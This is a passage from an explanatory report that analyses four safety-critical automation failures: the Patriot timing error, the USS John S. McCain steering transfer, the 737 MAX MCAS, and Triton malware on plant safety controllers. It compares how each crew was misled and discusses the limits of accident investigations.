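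The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the computer then converted to seconds. One-tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one-third has none in decimals, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut the number short. This lost about 0.0000000954 seconds per tick. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

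GAO calculates that this moved the range gate by 687 metres, which implies a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives as a Scud's approximate speed, the shift would be about 575 metres. Both figures are far above 137 metres, the shift at which GAO calculates that a Patriot could no longer track a Scud. GAO estimates that the gate had moved that far after about 20 hours, so the battery had probably been useless against Scuds for about 80 hours, apparently without the crew knowing.

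*Patriot info* (Orr, 1991) summarises a magazine article that said the Scud never appeared as a target on the battery's display, although the crew had received voice and data reports of it. The article attributed this to the missile's unusual speed. GAO's explanation is better supported, because its staff checked the Army's findings against the program.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after 8 hours. Engineers released a correction on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack. In the meantime, the project office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate. It did not say how long, because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery for long enough to lose a target. They could have worked out from the Israeli data that the shift would reach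 50%, the point at which tracking failed, after 20 hours.

Israeli commanders had this data because they attached recorders to their Patriots. American commanders also had portable recorders but didn't connect them because they feared that doing so might shut the system down. A one-way link to the recorder would have removed much of that risk.

An expiry rule might have saved the barracks, but partitions would not have, because the error was in the program that was supposed to do the calculation. Under such a rule, the computer could have warned the crew after 8 hours and marked its tracking as unreliable after 20, until someone restarted it. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock, but a Scud travels 100 to 150 kilometres in that time, so the crew would have needed to choose the moment carefully or have another battery cover for them.

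### Steering control on the USS John S. McCain

Just before 5:24 a.m. on 21 August 2017, the McCain turned across the bow of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. The crew believed the steering had failed, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigation agency, concluded that it was available throughout. Someone had unintentionally transferred steering control to another console, according to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019).

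The destroyer had a touch-screen system that let sailors steer from several stations. In its normal, computer-assisted mode, steering moved from one station to another only after sailors at both had pressed a button, as Miller, Rose and colleagues explain in an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica. In backup manual mode, any station could take the steering without permission. The designers wanted sailors elsewhere on the ship to be able to steer if an attack destroyed the bridge.

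The captain had ordered backup mode about 45 minutes before the collision because he distrusted the automated functions. The system had issued 63 alerts that month. Most were about steering, and most were quickly fixed.

At about 5:20 the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to control both course and speed, and ordered a sailor at the neighbouring console, the lee helm, to take over the speed. The transfer also moved steering to the lee helm. The helmsman turned the wheel, got no response and reported a loss of steering. Both consoles showed which station had control, but only in a small box of green text.

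The transfer also unlinked the throttles for the ship's two propeller shafts, so when an officer ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the port shaft. About two minutes before the collision, the port shaft was turning at 66 revolutions per minute and the starboard shaft at 90, according to Singapore's official investigation, the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018). The ship swung left, although the captain recalled that the rudder indicator read zero. He and his second in command concentrated on the steering, which had caused many alarms before.

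An officer then told sailors at the stern to take over the steering. They did, but a sailor on the bridge pressed an emergency button, mistakenly believing it would send control to the stern, and it brought control back to the bridge. Steering control shifted three times in less than half a minute, and at one point the rudder swung 33 degrees to the left. The Singaporean investigators attribute the swing to a steering test at the stern, while the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* says that the stern station was already set to that angle when it took control. The ships collided 3 minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's report.

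The NTSB recommended that destroyers with this system use the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency, which would have restored the rule that a transfer needs agreement at both stations. A narrower exception could have kept some protection in backup mode too, by allowing the stern station to take control alone but requiring agreement at both consoles for a transfer within the bridge. The exception was justified by the possible loss of the bridge, and a transfer between neighbouring consoles does not help in that emergency.

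### How the 737 MAX software gained authority

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both aircraft, a program called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. The software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable part of the tail that sets the aircraft's balance, to push the nose down. It relied on an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

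The first version of MCAS was meant for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It acted only if both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights, engineers extended it to low speeds. They raised the limit to 2.5 degrees because the tail has less effect at those speeds, and removed the g-force condition because the low-speed manoeuvres did not involve high g-forces. After these changes, a false reading from one sensor could trigger a much larger movement.

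The limit also applied to each activation separately. If the pilots corrected the stabiliser and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS could act again five seconds later. Without a correction, two activations could take the stabiliser close to the end of its travel, where pulling back on the controls might not raise the nose.

Lion Air's pilots faced several alerts at once, including alerts for conflicting airspeed readings and conflicting altitude readings. They countered MCAS more than 20 times but did not identify it, and Boeing had not described it in their flight manual. The aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors gave very different readings, but its alert for such disagreements did not work.

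The aircraft's previous crew had faced the same fault. They switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, adjusted the stabiliser by hand and landed safely, but their written report left out important details. According to Bellamy (2019), Indonesia's investigators named poor reporting by pilots, a misaligned sensor and weak oversight of the design among the causes.

The investigators' final report also faulted Boeing's assumptions about pilots. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Boeing followed official guidance in assuming pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. The investigators concluded that this assumption, combined with repeated activations, did not fit the hazard's rating of "Major", the third most serious category. The system's authority had grown, but Boeing still assessed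 a false activation as something a crew would easily handle.

Crews could not always regain control even when the cause was known. Before the Ethiopian crash, airlines had received instructions for dealing with MCAS. The crew cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, as instructed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand.

Two rules could have changed the outcome. One requires independent sensors to agree before software can move the tail. The other caps the total movement so that the pilots can always overpower the software with the control column. Boeing's redesign applies both. MCAS now compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree, and it acts only once for each high reading. When a sensor fails, the pilots fly without MCAS, because comparing two sensors does not show which one is wrong.

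### Triton and the plant that shut itself down

The Saudi plant's safety controllers monitored the process and stopped it when conditions became dangerous, much as the patrol vessel's interlock blocks the gun from firing. In 2017, intruders installed malicious software on these controllers that researchers call Triton. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment alleging that the software was meant to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal. The allegations have not been tested at trial.

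The software caused a fault instead, and the controllers shut down part of the plant, first in June and again in August. According to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), people mistook the June shutdown for an equipment failure, and the intruders stayed in the network for two more months. The August shutdown affected six controllers. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware* reports that control-room engineers saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant at that time.

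Accounts differ on who misread the first shutdown. Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the August incident, told a security conference that the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, had examined the system in June and blamed a mechanical fault. Schneider replied that it had not been on site, and that the plant had removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, where engineers found no fault. Disconnecting the processors had cleared their memory, so nobody could tell whether an attack had occurred.

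The laboratory's result was still informative. Suppose the examination would find a fault in four out of five broken controllers, but never in one that had been tampered with and then had its memory cleared. Finding no fault would then make tampering five times as likely, relative to a breakdown, as before. If the plant's staff had put the chance of an attack at 1% beforehand, they should have raised it to about 5%. That is still low, but it would justify checking the network records at a plant where, according to Gutmanis, the worst outcome was a release of toxic gas.

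*Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) concludes that the plant had not properly separated the safety controllers' network and had left the controllers open to reprogramming. Gutmanis said the plant's design was secure on paper, but the boundary between its office and control networks was badly configured. A separate safety network would have put another barrier in the intruders' way. Allowing new programs only during approved maintenance, and raising an alarm whenever anyone enabled programming, would have protected the controllers even if that barrier failed.

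Triton also shows that the four causes of a refusal can overlap. The controllers were compromised, but stopping the plant was the right response to a fault they could not resolve. An engineer who overrode the shutdown to restart production would have removed a protection that was still working.

### Where each crew was misled

The patrol vessel's diagnostic procedure traces a refused command from the console to the actuator. The comparison below applies this procedure to the four cases.

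| Case | Main cause | Time to diagnosis | Step at which people were misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Malfunction: a design error in the time calculation | Engineers corrected the error nine days before the attack, but the crew had no clear warning | Before the first step, because no target appeared and there was no refused command to trace |
| McCain | Mode error: steering moved to another console | Not found in the 3 minutes and 19 seconds before the collision; investigators used the ship's logs | "Was the sender authorised?" The helmsman did not know that his console had lost the steering |
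| 737 MAX | Malfunction: a false sensor reading, which the design turned into repeated commands | Not found during the Lion Air flight; Boeing warned airlines about a week later | "Was the sender authorised?" The pilots did not know that MCAS was also sending commands |
| Triton | Compromise: intruders altered the safety controllers | About two months after the first shutdown | "Did a rule inhibit it?" People took an unexplained shutdown for a breakdown |

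The Patriot and 737 MAX cases show gaps in the procedure. The procedure starts with a command that somebody gave, so it cannot help a crew that does not know a command is needed. The Patriot's crew needed a routine test with an artificial target to find out whether the battery could still track targets. The 737 MAX pilots' commands reached the tail, but MCAS kept reversing them. A crew should therefore also ask what else can command the part, and have a way to disconnect it. The Lion Air crew that landed safely disconnected MCAS without knowing that it existed.

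Earlier signs of trouble pointed to the right cause in three cases. The Israeli data revealed the Patriot's error, the previous Lion Air flight had the same fault, and the June shutdown had the same cause as the one in August. On the McCain, however, the earlier steering alarms misled the officers about the cause. A history of faults is a good reason to investigate between voyages, but in an emergency it can make a crew too confident about the cause.

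Restarting the Patriot would have restored its tracking, but removing power from the plant's processors erased the evidence of an attack.

### Limits of case evidence

Investigators study failures, so their reports cannot show how often the same arrangement works. Miller and colleagues write that the McCain's navigation system operated for years without a major incident. Two other captains had told the McCain's captain that they also considered the system's automated functions too complex for crowded waters. If most captains used backup mode in such waters, its use on a ship that collided would not be surprising. To measure the mode's danger, the Navy would need to count safe passages in each mode and the accidental transfers that crews noticed in time.

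Hindsight also makes the important warning stand out from the rest. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, while learning to use a system designed against aircraft to stop missiles. The Israeli data was one of several sources of information its engineers were handling. An investigator who knows what happened at the barracks cannot easily judge how obvious it was at the time that the engineers should calculate the 20-hour limit.

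The Singaporean investigators put another person in the role of the Alnic MC's master in a simulator, to see whether he would act differently. Like the real master, he slowed down instead of turning, but he ordered full astern, while the real master had ordered only half ahead. The test is a useful check on the claim that any competent master would have turned, but it involved only one person, who may have expected an emergency because he was in a simulator.

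An investigation cannot rerun an accident with a different rule. If the McCain's system had required both stations to agree, the helmsman would probably have kept the steering, but the unlinked throttles could still have pulled the ship to the left. He might or might not have corrected the turn with the rudder in time. Investigators and operators can also disagree about which cause mattered most. The NTSB found that the design of the touch-screen controls made the crew's errors more likely, but a Navy spokesman said the system had not played a major role.

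Even good records can omit a crucial detail. The McCain's logs showed that the steering had moved to the lee helm and that the equipment had not malfunctioned, but not who had moved it. All three sailors at the consoles denied touching the control.
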